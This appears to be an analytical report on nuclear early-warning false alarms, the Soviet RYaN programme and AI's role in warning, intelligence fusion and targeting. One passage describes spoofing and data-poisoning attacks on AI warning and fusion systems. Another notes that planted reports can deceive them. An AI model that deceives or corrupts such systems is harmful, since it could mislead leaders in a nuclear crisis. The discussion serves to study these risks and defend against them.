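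Four incidents in those eighteen months escalated to a threat conference, which brought in senior officers. No incident had ever led to a missile attack conference, the call that would include the president. Two of the four were the alarms of November 1979 and 3 June 1980. The other two occurred in October 1979 and March 1980. In October, a radar in Oregon misidentified an old rocket body falling out of orbit as a missile fired from a submarine. William Odom, a White House military aide, took the call at four in the morning and later said it had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In March, Soviet forces fired four real missiles in a training exercise near the Kuril Islands. Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) records that the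 possible paths of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

NORAD told the senators that computers and communications equipment sent out false data two or three times a year, but until June 1980 nobody had kept a record. After the 1979 alarm, Brown assured Carter that new testing rules had eliminated the possibility of a repeat, but four months later test data entered the warning system as real on two consecutive days, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On the first day, a computer matched a simulated target to a real one. On the second, an operator in Australia followed a mistaken instruction and put a switch in the wrong position. Staff caught both errors immediately because they knew a test was under way. The Air Force then built a separate test site for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress.

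### How close did they come?

Accounts of the 1979 alarm contradict each other on basic facts. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and no American nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of high alert, says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. The most dramatic account comes from a U.S. Air Force press office feature, *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, in which Smith says that commanders notified the president and that the Soviet Union raised its own readiness in response, "nearly starting a real World War III".

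Brown's version is the most credible of these. He had a motive to reassure, but he wrote his account in secret, within two weeks of the event, for a president who could have had it checked. Smith's feature celebrates the unit that now keeps tests away from live systems, and its claim about the president conflicts with the record. When NORAD briefed Senator Gary Hart in December 1979, he asked why nobody had told the president at the time.

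The best-known story about these alarms may have the wrong date. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles and then 2,200. In his account, Odom called off the alarm a minute before Brzezinski was due to ring the president. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The numbers fit June better, since SAC's screens showed 200 missiles and then 2,020 that night, compared with 1,400 in November. Whichever date is right, the story matters because in it the false warning nearly reaches the president, although the officers on duty had doubted it almost from the start.

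The larger dispute is about how dangerous the incidents were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" had the United States come close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980, because trained people had judged the data correctly at every step. The GAO auditors wrote that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis. Brown gave different assessments to different audiences. *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), a memo on handling questions, recommended saying that there was no chance the military would do anything irreversible because of ambiguous computer data. In *False Missile Alert*, written a few days earlier for Carter alone, Brown called the situation "very serious" and said that his confidence in the computers had weakened further.

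Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studied the alarms, thinks the optimists draw too much comfort from good luck. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* summarises his argument that the same errors could have been far more dangerous if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. The March 1980 exercise shows that this was a realistic worry. If the Soviet Union had fired those four missiles while NORAD's screens were showing 1,400, the satellites would have detected real launches, and officers would have lost some of their best evidence that the attack was false. A series of harmless false alarms is therefore weak evidence of how the system would perform in worse conditions, although Sagan's argument doesn't show that war was close on any of these nights.

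### What one alarm is worth

The officers who doubted these warnings were reasoning, perhaps without thinking of it this way, from the fact that nuclear attacks are extremely rare. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much difference this makes. If the sensors never miss a real attack, the rule comes to this:

chance that an alarm is real = chance of an attack ÷ (chance of an attack + chance of a false alarm)

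Nobody knows the true numbers, but suppose for illustration that the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 10 million and that a sensor gives a false alarm once every 1,000 days. Over 10 million days, the sensor would sound about one real alarm and 10,000 false ones. An officer who hears an alarm should therefore put the chance of an attack at roughly 1 in 10,000, even though the sensor is right on 999 days out of 1,000.

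| Situation | Daily chance of attack | Daily chance of a false warning | Chance that the warning is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, ordinary day | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | about 0.01% |
| Two independent sensors agree, ordinary day | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | about 9% |
| Two sensors agree but can share a fault, ordinary day | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 9,900 | about 0.1% |
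| One sensor, crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 50% |
| Two sensors agree but can share a fault, crisis | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 9,900 | about 91% |

A second sensor helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first one's. Two such sensors would both give false alarms on the same day only once in a million days, so when both report an attack, the chance that it is real rises to about 9 per cent. But if a common-cause failure, a single fault that makes both sensors wrong together, occurs once in 10,000 days, false agreement is about a hundred times more frequent and the chance of a real attack falls to about 0.1 per cent. Once the sensors are reasonably good, shared faults cause far more false agreements than separate faults do.

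If a crisis raises the chance of an attack on a given day to 1 in 1,000, a single alarm from the same sensor means there is about a 50 per cent chance that an attack is under way. If two sensors agree, the chance is about 91 per cent, even allowing for shared faults. That is roughly the level at which the leader in the earlier example, who had no submarines to fall back on, would be ready to fire.

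The crisis figure depends heavily on a guess about the enemy's intentions. A leader who thinks the chance of attack is 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100,000 will believe a single alarm has about a 50 per cent chance of being real, when the correct figure is about 1 per cent. False alarms may also be more frequent in a crisis, when both sides move forces, test equipment and perhaps interfere with each other's sensors.

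The same reasoning explains why a blank screen can be evidence. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2015), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, built a model that updates the probability of an attack with each new signal, and applied it to the weeks before Pearl Harbor. They found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried a good deal of information, which analysts at the time misinterpreted. That silence made an attack more likely, whereas the lack of a satellite signal in 1979 made one less likely, because working satellites would almost certainly have detected 1,400 missiles. If they would miss such an attack only once in 1,000 times, a blank satellite display divides the odds of one by 1,000.

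### Why two kinds of sensor

The United States checks satellite warnings against radar, which relies on different physics. Sunlight on clouds can trigger an infrared sensor but gives no radar echo. The rising Moon, which triggered a radar alarm, doesn't look like a rocket motor to an infrared sensor. Petrov's alarm came from satellites alone and the Thule alarm from a single radar, so in both cases people had to judge for themselves whether the warning was real.

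Using different kinds of sensor doesn't protect against an error that enters after the sensors. In the 1979 test, according to Smith, simulated launch messages came from both radars and satellites, so the two kinds of sensor agreed perfectly on NORAD's display. This common-cause failure was exposed by readings that the satellites and the radars watching for submarine-launched missiles also sent directly to SAC and the Pentagon, bypassing NORAD's computers. The faulty chip of 1980 could not corrupt those readings either. But Hart and Goldwater note that data from all the other sensors went only to NORAD. A false report of land-based missiles alone would have been harder for the other command posts to check.

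The 1995 alarm shows a different limit of checking sensors against each other. More sensors could have correctly confirmed the rocket, because it was real, but they would not have supplied the message from the Norwegians that the Russian officers were missing.

### Where to set the alarm

Every sensor also needs a detection threshold, the point at which a signal is strong enough, or enough like a missile, to raise an alarm. Warning satellites in 1980 compared each heat source with the recorded signatures of Soviet missiles. Requiring a very close match would exclude most fires and reflections, but might also exclude a new type of missile or one partly hidden by cloud. Accepting a loose match would catch nearly every missile, but overwhelm the staff with false detections. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Hart and Goldwater called finding the balance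 "a continuing problem".

The best warning threshold depends on how bad each error would be. Blum and Paté-Cornell's model compares the harm of a false alert with that of a missed one, and accounts for the time needed to respond, since a correct warning is useless if it comes too late. For nuclear weapons both errors could be catastrophic, so no single threshold is satisfactory. The United States has therefore used several, setting the first one low and attaching only modest actions to it. A weak signal leads to a phone call between duty officers, a stronger one brings in generals, and only the strongest would reach the president.

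Modest responses to a warning also carry risks. In 1980 SAC's bombers waited on the ground, so crews had to start their engines at any sign of attack or risk destruction on the runway. Soviet intelligence might notice, and Soviet officers might then raise their own readiness. When reporters asked whether this could set off a chain reaction, an American official could only express hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. After the June alarms, SAC slightly raised its threshold for alerting crews. Under most conditions, its duty officer now had to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data first. Repeated false alarms could also lead staff to ignore a real one, and Brown told Carter that he was determined to prevent this.

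### What machine learning could add

A better classifier can partly avoid this trade-off. If software distinguishes missiles from everything else more accurately, the same threshold yields fewer false alarms and fewer missed attacks. Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force for this purpose. It should prevent mistakes like the Thule and Petrov alarms, since both came from natural events that resembled missiles and that recur often enough for a system to learn them. Agahi points out that software could also detect a failing sensor from unusual patterns in its readings.

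Suppose, again for illustration, that machine learning made false alarms ten times rarer, so that a sensor gave one every 10,000 days. On an ordinary day, the chance that an alarm signalled a real attack would then be about 1 in 1,000, still low enough to dismiss. In the crisis example, the chance would rise from 50 per cent to about 91 per cent. Leaders would face fewer false alarms, but each would be more dangerous because they would have better reason to believe it.

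That makes it important to know whether the improvement is real, which is very hard to establish. If a system runs for a number of days without a false alarm, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that its daily false-alarm rate is below about 3 divided by that number. To show with that confidence that a system gives fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 days, its owners would have to run it for 30,000 days, or about 82 years, without one. Engineers can replay decades of sensor recordings much faster, but replays test only the classifier, and the failures of 1979 and 1980 were in the test procedures, the message format and the wiring around it.

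AI could also save time by cross-checking signals faster. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, expect well-used automation in nuclear operations to give leaders more time in a crisis, and Lin agrees that AI could help resolve conflicting signals faster. Past incidents suggest that it could save a few minutes, which would be a large gain for a president with seven minutes to decide. In 1979 officers noticed the mismatch within one minute but took up to six minutes to rule out an attack. On 3 June 1980 they suspected the error almost at once but needed half an hour to close the incident. Software that continuously compared every data route could have flagged the discrepancy in seconds. It would not shorten the wait for a second sensor, because a radar cannot detect a missile before it rises above the horizon.

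Much of this benefit doesn't need machine learning. In June 1980 a NORAD chip wrote 2s in place of zeros. An AI trained to recognise missiles would not have caught this fault. NORAD responded with ordinary engineering repairs. It added programs that checked each outgoing message against the data behind it and a screen that showed its staff what the other command posts were receiving, and it changed its line-test message so that it no longer looked like an attack.

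One argument against giving AI a larger role is that there are no real attacks to train it on. A system would have to train partly on simulated attacks, and would learn to recognise the features of simulations. If a simulated attack leaked into the live system, as happened in 1979, it would resemble the training examples more closely than a real attack would, and the AI might well report it with very high confidence. The training data could also lack unusual natural events. A classifier trained before September 1983 might have had no examples of sunlight striking clouds at the angle that caused the satellite false alarm Petrov handled.

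An enemy could also try to deceive the system. Horowitz and colleagues describe two methods. In spoofing, an attacker crafts an input that a neural network misidentifies with high confidence. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the system learns the wrong thing. They wrote in 2019 that training a network on such attacks reduced the danger but that no complete solution was known. Fooling a warning satellite is harder than altering a picture, because the attacker would have to create or disguise a heat source hundreds of metres long or break into the data link. Few states would want to convince a nuclear power that it was under attack, although a third country hoping to provoke a war might. Hiding a real launch would be a more obvious use of such deception.

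Lin argues that an AI responsible for combining all the early-warning data in November 1979 would almost certainly have concluded that the attack was real. A realistic training tape contains, by definition, all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so detecting the error required information from beyond that data. Leaders would then have received a false warning along with false confidence in it, and automation bias could have made the warning harder to question.

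The argument is right about an AI that received only NORAD's processed data, but the record of that morning suggests that the conclusion depends on which data the AI receives. The officers who caught the error did so chiefly by checking other sensor data, which had reached them by a route the test had not contaminated. An AI with access to both routes could have made the same comparison, probably faster. It would have been fooled only if all its data came from the contaminated stream, which is a real danger if designers replace several separate displays with one convenient, combined display.

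One reply to Lin is that an AI could also use evidence from outside the sensors. It could check whether a test was scheduled that day, whether Soviet bombers and submarines had moved, or whether the Soviet leadership had taken shelter. Khrushchev's presence in New York during the 1960 alarm was evidence of this kind, and the Norwegian launch notice would have resolved the 1995 alarm if the radar crews had received it. CNAS similarly favours designs that combine machine speed and precision with the flexibility of human judgement.

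Test schedules and launch notices are the easiest of these to add, because they are factual and a system can match them to a signal in seconds. Evidence about intentions is much less reliable. It would be most reassuring on a quiet day, when officers already have good reason to doubt an alarm because attacks are so rare. In a crisis, an adversary might move its bombers and shelter its leaders because it feared being attacked itself. An AI that counted these signs as independent confirmation would become more certain of an attack when a false alarm was most likely to be believed.

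## Combining intelligence to judge whether an attack is coming

Governments rely on spies, intercepted messages, photographs and news reports to learn what missile sensors can't detect, such as whether an adversary has moved its bombers or sheltered its leaders, and why. Intelligence fusion combines these sources into one assessment. The assessment may reach a leader weeks before any missile alarm, and it will affect how readily the leader believes a later alarm.

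### From scattered reports to a shared picture

Suppose a country starts collecting reports to find out what a rival's mobile missile launchers are doing. A satellite photographs a launcher on a road at nine o'clock. Twenty minutes later, a listening post picks up a launcher crew's radio ten kilometres from that spot. That evening, an agent says that a launcher has left its garrison.

Analysts or software then work out which reports describe the same object. A single launcher driving at 30 kilometres an hour could account for both the photograph and the radio signal. Counting two launchers as one leaves a missile uncounted, and counting one launcher as three can make a routine patrol look like a mass departure.

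Analysts should also give the reports different weights. The standard method for combining position estimates weights each measurement by one divided by the square of its typical error. If a photograph is accurate to 100 metres and a radio fix taken at the same moment is accurate to 1,000, the photograph gets a hundred times the weight, and the combined position is slightly more accurate than the photograph alone. The method works only if the two errors are independent and analysts know how large they are. Nobody can measure the error in a human agent's reports the way an engineer can measure a camera's.

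The results go onto a shared map, so commanders in different places see the same launcher positions and the same mistakes. The last step is to infer from the map what the rival intends to do.

### Why intentions are harder than positions

Analysts can check a launcher's reported position with another satellite pass. Engineers can test matching software on vehicles whose locations they already know, count its errors and improve it.

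Combining intelligence this way does not work for judging intentions. The launcher may have left its garrison to fire, to rehearse, or to avoid being destroyed by an attack that its own commanders fear, and it looks the same in each case. The rival's leader may not have decided anything yet, or may decide today and change their mind tomorrow.

If analysts predict an attack and none comes, they may have been wrong, or the rival may have called it off after seeing the analysts' country prepare. If the attack does come, the analysts learn too late that they were right. Nobody can therefore assemble the large collection of past cases, correctly labelled "about to launch a nuclear attack" or "not about to", that a machine-learning system would need.

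The best substitute is a source who can see the rival's plans. In Schaefer, Jones and Fischer's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of translated East German intelligence files with commentary, the former CIA officer Benjamin Fischer contrasts such sources with "observable intelligence", which is what an outsider can see and count. The Soviet Union relied on observable intelligence in the 1980s because it had no agent who could report an American decision to attack.

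### RYaN, the Soviet watch for a surprise attack

RYaN was a Soviet intelligence programme named after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, launched it in May 1981 at a conference where he and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, said that the United States was actively preparing for nuclear war.

Soviet leaders had some reason to worry about a surprise attack. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, found that the Soviet Union kept no bombers ready on the runway and usually had fewer than a fifth of its missile submarines at sea. The Soviets also calculated that the American Pershing II missiles due in West Germany in late 1983 would cut Moscow's warning time to about eight minutes. They were probably mistaken. Warsaw Pact sources put the missile's range at 2,500 kilometres,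 but its real range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from its planned sites.

In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its London office a list of seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones, which included checking how much blood the blood banks held and watching the heads of churches and banks. The list kept growing. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) covers five areas, and most of its signs have an innocent explanation:

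| Area | A sign that agents were to look for | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Many official cars parked at the White House | A late meeting on any subject |
| Military | Soldiers confined to base and issued with protective gear | An exercise |
| Intelligence services | Closer surveillance of Soviet citizens abroad | A hunt for spies |
| Civil defence | A mass campaign for blood donors | A shortage of blood |
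| Economic | Mass slaughter of livestock and storage of the meat | Drought, or a fall in prices |

The KGB had already dismissed the innocent explanation for some signs. The catalogue warns that the largest museums might close "under the pretext of repair work", and that troops might stay in training areas under the pretext of an exercise. An agent would still have had reason to report a museum's closure after learning that the repairs were real.

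Fischer thinks the list of warning signs drew on Hitler's surprise attack of 1941 and on how the Warsaw Pact itself would have prepared for war. Countries once needed months to mobilise, but the KGB understood that a nuclear attack might need very little visible preparation. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (1984), by the East German spy chief Markus Wolf, records a KGB general, Lev Shapkin, explaining that about a third of the West's nuclear forces were always ready to fire, so a decision to attack would not necessarily produce all the listed signs. Shapkin wanted to keep only the signs that an attacker could not avoid giving.

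Many of the military entries in RYaN's catalogue are sensible, such as the removal of nuclear weapons from storage or the hurried departure of missile submarines from port. Nate Jones, a historian who also comments on the files, finds that the programme looks more rational in the complete catalogue than in earlier excerpts. RYaN's watchers had identified the two aircraft from which an American president would command a nuclear war.

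The greater weakness was in combining the indicators. By 1986 the East Germans were covering 226 of 292, some more fully than others. Fischer finds no evidence that either service ranked the indicators or gave them numerical weights, and doubts that they ever fully dealt with the danger of a false positive. The files don't record how many indicators together would have meant war.

### A score for the balance of power

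The KGB also had a computer model for comparing Soviet and American power, according to intelligence reports cited by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. It held about 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data, chosen because Soviet analysts thought such factors had decided the Second World War. Some 200 people kept it up to date. The model expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. The KGB considered the Soviet Union safe from an American first strike at 60 percent and would have preferred 70. Below 40 percent, the KGB would tell the political leadership that it could no longer guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the figure had fallen to 45 percent.

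The model calculated how close the United States was to decisive superiority, but it could not show whether an attack was coming. Nobody could answer that question, so the designers had relied on the assumption that the United States might attack if it became decisively superior. Bad news about the Soviet economy could therefore appear as a growing danger of war, even if nothing had changed in Washington. The model gave its result as an exact number, and the Board suspected that this appealed to the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, because nearly all its senior members had trained as engineers.

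It is uncertain how much the score mattered. One partly redacted passage of the review mentions a Soviet pre-emptive attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. But the Board found no evidence that the model was tied to military plans or that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on it. The East German files also describe persistent software problems, and in Wolf's note Shapkin warns from Soviet experience that badly designed computer projects might never be used.

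### How asking for signs of war produced them

The best-known criticism of RYaN comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He called RYaN "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment". Moscow told its officers abroad to report alarming signs, and the officers did so even when they did not believe what they were reporting. The reports alarmed Moscow, which asked for more.

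The list made this likely because it covered signs of war but not signs of peace, so a diligent officer could raise the alarm much more easily than reduce it. Even good contrary evidence could be reinterpreted. The KGB and East German intelligence had well-placed agents at NATO headquarters, who supplied detailed knowledge of the alliance's procedures for detecting a Warsaw Pact attack in a crisis. According to Schaefer and colleagues, the two services simply declared that NATO could also use these procedures to launch an attack.

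The KGB kept reporting possible signs of a surprise attack after the fear of one had passed. After Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed deep nuclear cuts at Reykjavik, the KGB's *About Results of Intelligence Activities to Note Indicators* (1986) listed NATO's consultations about the summit in a monthly report on signs of surprise attack. The monthly reports continued until April 1989.

Gordievsky's account needs qualifying, because not every report was alarming. Vadim Bakatin, the KGB's last chairman, recalled RYaN as window dressing that amounted to regular reports that no country intended to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days. Wolf's officers thought it a waste of time. Some people inside the system also saw the danger. Shapkin spoke in 1984 of the problem of not being deceived by the large number of indicators, and Wolf, in his note, called for constant checks on whether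 events "actually constitute a crisis or not".

### Did Able Archer nearly start a war?

In November 1983 NATO staffs rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an annual exercise called Able Archer. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) recounts the script, in which proxy wars in Yemen, Syria and Iran draw in the superpowers and Soviet forces take Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. That year's exercise used a new format for nuclear orders. Staff put on protective suits and moved to an alternate headquarters. Larger manoeuvres that autumn had flown 16,000 American troops to Europe under radio silence. All of these resemble entries in the KGB's catalogue, although the surviving version dates from the following year.

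Gordievsky said that on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent its European offices urgent telegrams incorrectly reporting an alert at American bases and suggesting that the countdown to a first strike might have begun. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later reviewed hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews. It found that the Soviet Union had put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert, and concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive, which fought for 12 years to get the review released, considers it the strongest evidence that the danger was real.

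Sceptics have used Warsaw Pact records to argue the opposite. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, finds that RYaN was "nowhere near operational" in November 1983 and that the Pact watched the exercise calmly. The East German files support the first point. On 7 November, the day the exercise began, an East German general sent a summary of Wolf's talks with the head of KGB foreign intelligence. In it, the KGB head says that work on detecting a surprise attack is continuing and that Moscow has taken no central decisions. The KGB set up its special RYaN division only in July 1984, and the East Germans did not start systematic work until 1985. Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, reviews the same files and judges that the usual story that RYaN played a central part in the crisis is "probably wrong".

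Soviet leaders were also milder in private than in their speeches. In 1981 Andropov told the East German security minister that the United States was preparing for war "but it is not willing to start a war". In May 1983 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the Politburo that he did not think the Americans would dare use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason. However, History News Network lists a *Pravda* article from November 1983 in which the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, said that the Soviet Union could not tell a NATO exercise from a real attack. He may have meant it, or he may have been trying to discourage such exercises.

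There is good evidence that Soviet leaders feared American intentions in the early 1980s, and Fischer, who doubts much of the story, accepts it. But there is little evidence that they mistook Able Archer for an attack, and even less that RYaN contributed to any such mistake. No RYaN report from that month had turned up when Jones reviewed the files, and the Soviet archives remain closed.

American analysts had as much trouble judging Soviet intentions. In two 1984 estimates, they wrote that they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Board found the evidence too weak for such certainty, and said the analysts had explained away facts that did not fit. During the exercise, the American officers in charge noticed the unusual Soviet alert and did nothing about it. The Board thought this was the right decision, but noted that the officers had made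 it by instinct, without guidance on what the alert might mean.

### What fusion software does today

Armed forces now use software for much of the work that the KGB did with binders. Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone video automatically. It grew into the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. The system puts satellite images and other feeds on one map and helps staff choose targets. Few figures on its accuracy are public. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven's rate was about 60 per cent, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Newer models may well do much better.

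India used software of this kind during its four days of fighting with Pakistan, another nuclear power, in May 2025. That October, Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni said the army had used 23 applications, including one that combined electronic intelligence to identify and rank threats. He put the accuracy at 94 per cent. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the army counted as a correct answer, how it checked, and what happened in the other 6 per cent of cases.

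Both sets of figures concern facts that someone could check afterwards, such as whether an object was a tank or which unit a radar belonged to. They do not show how well any system could judge whether Pakistan was about to escalate.

Modern software would, however, have far more data than the KGB had. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative based on interviews with 32 experts, describes the "digital exhaust" that people leave through phones, cameras and commercial data. A KGB officer had to walk past the White House to count parked cars, whereas software could count them every hour at every ministry in a capital and compare the totals with years of records. The count would be much better, but there would still be many possible reasons for the cars being there.

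### How fusion could make a mistake less likely

Software could help most by showing that feared preparations are absent. If a rival's bombers are at their usual bases, its warheads are in storage and its submarines are in port, an attack with those forces is not imminent. This is reassuring only if the system separates indicators that were checked and found absent from those that were never checked. The East Germans' total of 226 indicators covered "in varying degrees" does not make that distinction clear. Shapkin's point also limits this approach, because missiles that are always ready to fire can be launched without any preparations to detect.

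Software could also keep contrary evidence in view. The Board recommended that in the gravest cases analysts set out every major explanation instead of looking for a single conclusion. For Soviet behaviour in 1983 these were propaganda, a power struggle in the Kremlin, and real fear of an American attack. Analysts would separately rate how likely each explanation was and how dangerous it would be to reject it wrongly. The Board thought analysts in 1984 could reasonably have rated propaganda or a power struggle most likely, but should have seen that wrongly dismissing real fear carried the greatest risk.

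A fusion system could apply this to every new report by comparing how well the report fits each explanation. Suppose a certain sign appears in nine out of ten preparations for an attack and in three out of ten ordinary crises. Seeing it should triple the estimated odds of an attack. If the sign is equally common in both, it should not change the estimate, however alarming it looks. Many of the KGB's political signs were probably almost as common in ordinary crises as in preparations for an attack. The proportions for nuclear attacks would have to be guesses, but an analyst can challenge a written guess more easily than a general sense of menace.

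The third benefit is that AI could save time. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official at the White House, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that an advanced AI model might combine intelligence in a nuclear crisis faster than people and perhaps more accurately. Analysts who no longer had to sort thousands of images could spend their time questioning sources, but only if their superiors let them. However, at a roundtable summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), one panellist argued that slowness can calm a crisis, because diplomacy through human channels gives both sides room for restraint.

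Shaw and colleagues go further and suggest that rapid analysis of more data should give deeper insight into an adversary's intent. This is the least convincing of the claimed benefits. One of their interviewees, describing efforts to understand Russian nuclear decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic, said that Vladimir Putin "didn't talk to anyone", and more computing would not have made up for the lack of conversations to analyse.

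### Copies, smooth summaries and fakes

A fusion system can give one source too much weight by counting it several times. Suppose an agent's report should multiply the odds of an attack by five. If it arrives by three routes, perhaps directly, through an ally and in a leaked news story, and the software treats them as independent, it will multiply the odds by 125. A 1 in 1,000 chance of attack would then become about 11 per cent instead of about 0.5 per cent. RYaN was open to a related mistake. The KGB required the East Germans to model their catalogue of warning signs strictly on its own, so if both services had reported the same signs, their agreement would have been partly due to the shared list.

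Summaries can also leave out doubts about the evidence. An analyst may write that a source of unknown reliability heard a rumour, and after two rounds of summarising only the rumour remains. One expert interviewed by Shaw and colleagues feared that AI could instantly produce briefings so detailed and polished that a president would assume subordinates had already applied their own judgement to them. The mistaken report about the Chinese cargo ship passed up the chain in much this way, after AI had helped produce and format the finding.

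An adversary can also corrupt the information, either by poisoning a model's training data or by planting false reports for the model to read. During the Cold War, intelligence agencies planted false information through double agents. The Board quotes the FBI as saying that American agencies sometimes gave these agents material that the other side could read as a sign of American plans for a pre-emptive attack. Deception meant for some other purpose may thus have supplied RYaN with apparent signs of the attack it was built to detect.

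AI has made convincing fakes much easier to produce. AI Frontiers reports that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images online and spread them, and that recent Chinese war games rehearse battles in which each side uses AI to try to distort what the other's AI perceives. An expert in the Nuclear Threat Initiative study worried that a leader might receive faked audio or video of trusted people over an unsecured channel. The study also cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who expects that inserting false data into an adversary's systems will become easier than detecting it. In a crisis, a fake could do harm if a leader believed it for an hour, even if experts soon identified it.

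The study's central argument is that keeping a human in the loop is necessary but not enough, because a leader who reasons well from false information can still make a disastrous choice. Some interviewees called this "good decisions based on bad information". The study reports a range of opinions without testing them, but RYaN gives the argument some historical support, since people made every decision in that programme.

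The proposed defences are partial. Shaw and colleagues suggest a "multi-model rule", in which several different AI models would vote on a warning. Voting helps if the models make different mistakes, but much less if they learned from the same data or are reading the same forged report. Cryptographic records could show exactly which data trained a model and whether anyone had altered them, but not whether the data were true, so a double agent's false report would pass the check.

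Participants at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable wanted the people and the software tested together, since a model that does well alone may still mislead a tired officer. An exercise could plant forged or duplicated reports and measure how often the team notices. The organisers also proposed that a tool brought in for a supporting task should be reviewed and tested again before it is used for more sensitive decisions. Going from locating launchers to judging why they have moved should count as such a change, even if the same software does both.

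## Targeting, and the fear of losing one's nuclear forces

Commanders can also use a map that combines data from several sources on launchers, radars and headquarters to choose what to destroy. AI speeds up this targeting, and its effect on nuclear risk depends largely on what is hit. A nuclear-armed state that loses missile launchers, or the satellites that carry its nuclear orders, may start to doubt that it can still retaliate, whereas the loss of a fuel depot would leave it sure that it could.

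### Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

Targeting usually starts with a detection, such as a vehicle in a drone video. Staff then identify the object, locate it, check that the law and their orders permit a strike, and choose a weapon. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalls in a *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that analysts in 2017 typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video, until Project Maven automated part of the search. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), AI systems in this year's war combined hundreds of intelligence sources and recommended targets, with the Maven Smart System at the centre. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that a US Army corps had earlier used Maven to do with 20 people work that took 2,000 in 2003.

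The United States began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, called this nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). His headquarters, CENTCOM, reports in its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) that American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets by 6 April. General Dan Caine, America's most senior officer, said more than 4,000 of these targets had emerged in real time, LatestLY reports.

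That is an average of about 340 targets a day, or one every four minutes. It is hard to say how much of this pace was due to AI. AFCEA (2026), a military communications association, quotes Stanley contrasting the campaign with the 13 or 14 targets a day that the Army teaches a single fire support cell to handle. But the 340 a day came from a whole command, equal to about 25 such cells, and Stanley did not say how many cells took part. In a written statement, Stanley said that AI cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and also that it cut the time needed to synchronise targeting from weeks to hours. These figures probably differ because software finishes some steps in seconds while people still need hours to agree on a plan.

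Speed can also protect people. The Washington Institute reports that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credits AI with cutting the time it takes to get threat warnings to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Nine months later, the Pentagon had still not released its findings. American officials have confirmed US involvement to reporters, and press accounts blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of American reporting, says planners used old coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency.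 The school had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017.

If that account is right, haste alone does not explain the mistake. Somebody could have corrected the record at any time in nine years, and armed forces normally prepare their opening targets well before a war. AI may have made things worse by allowing a bad record to lead to a strike with fewer people checking it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such tragedies often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that simply copies current military tasks can speed up this type of error.

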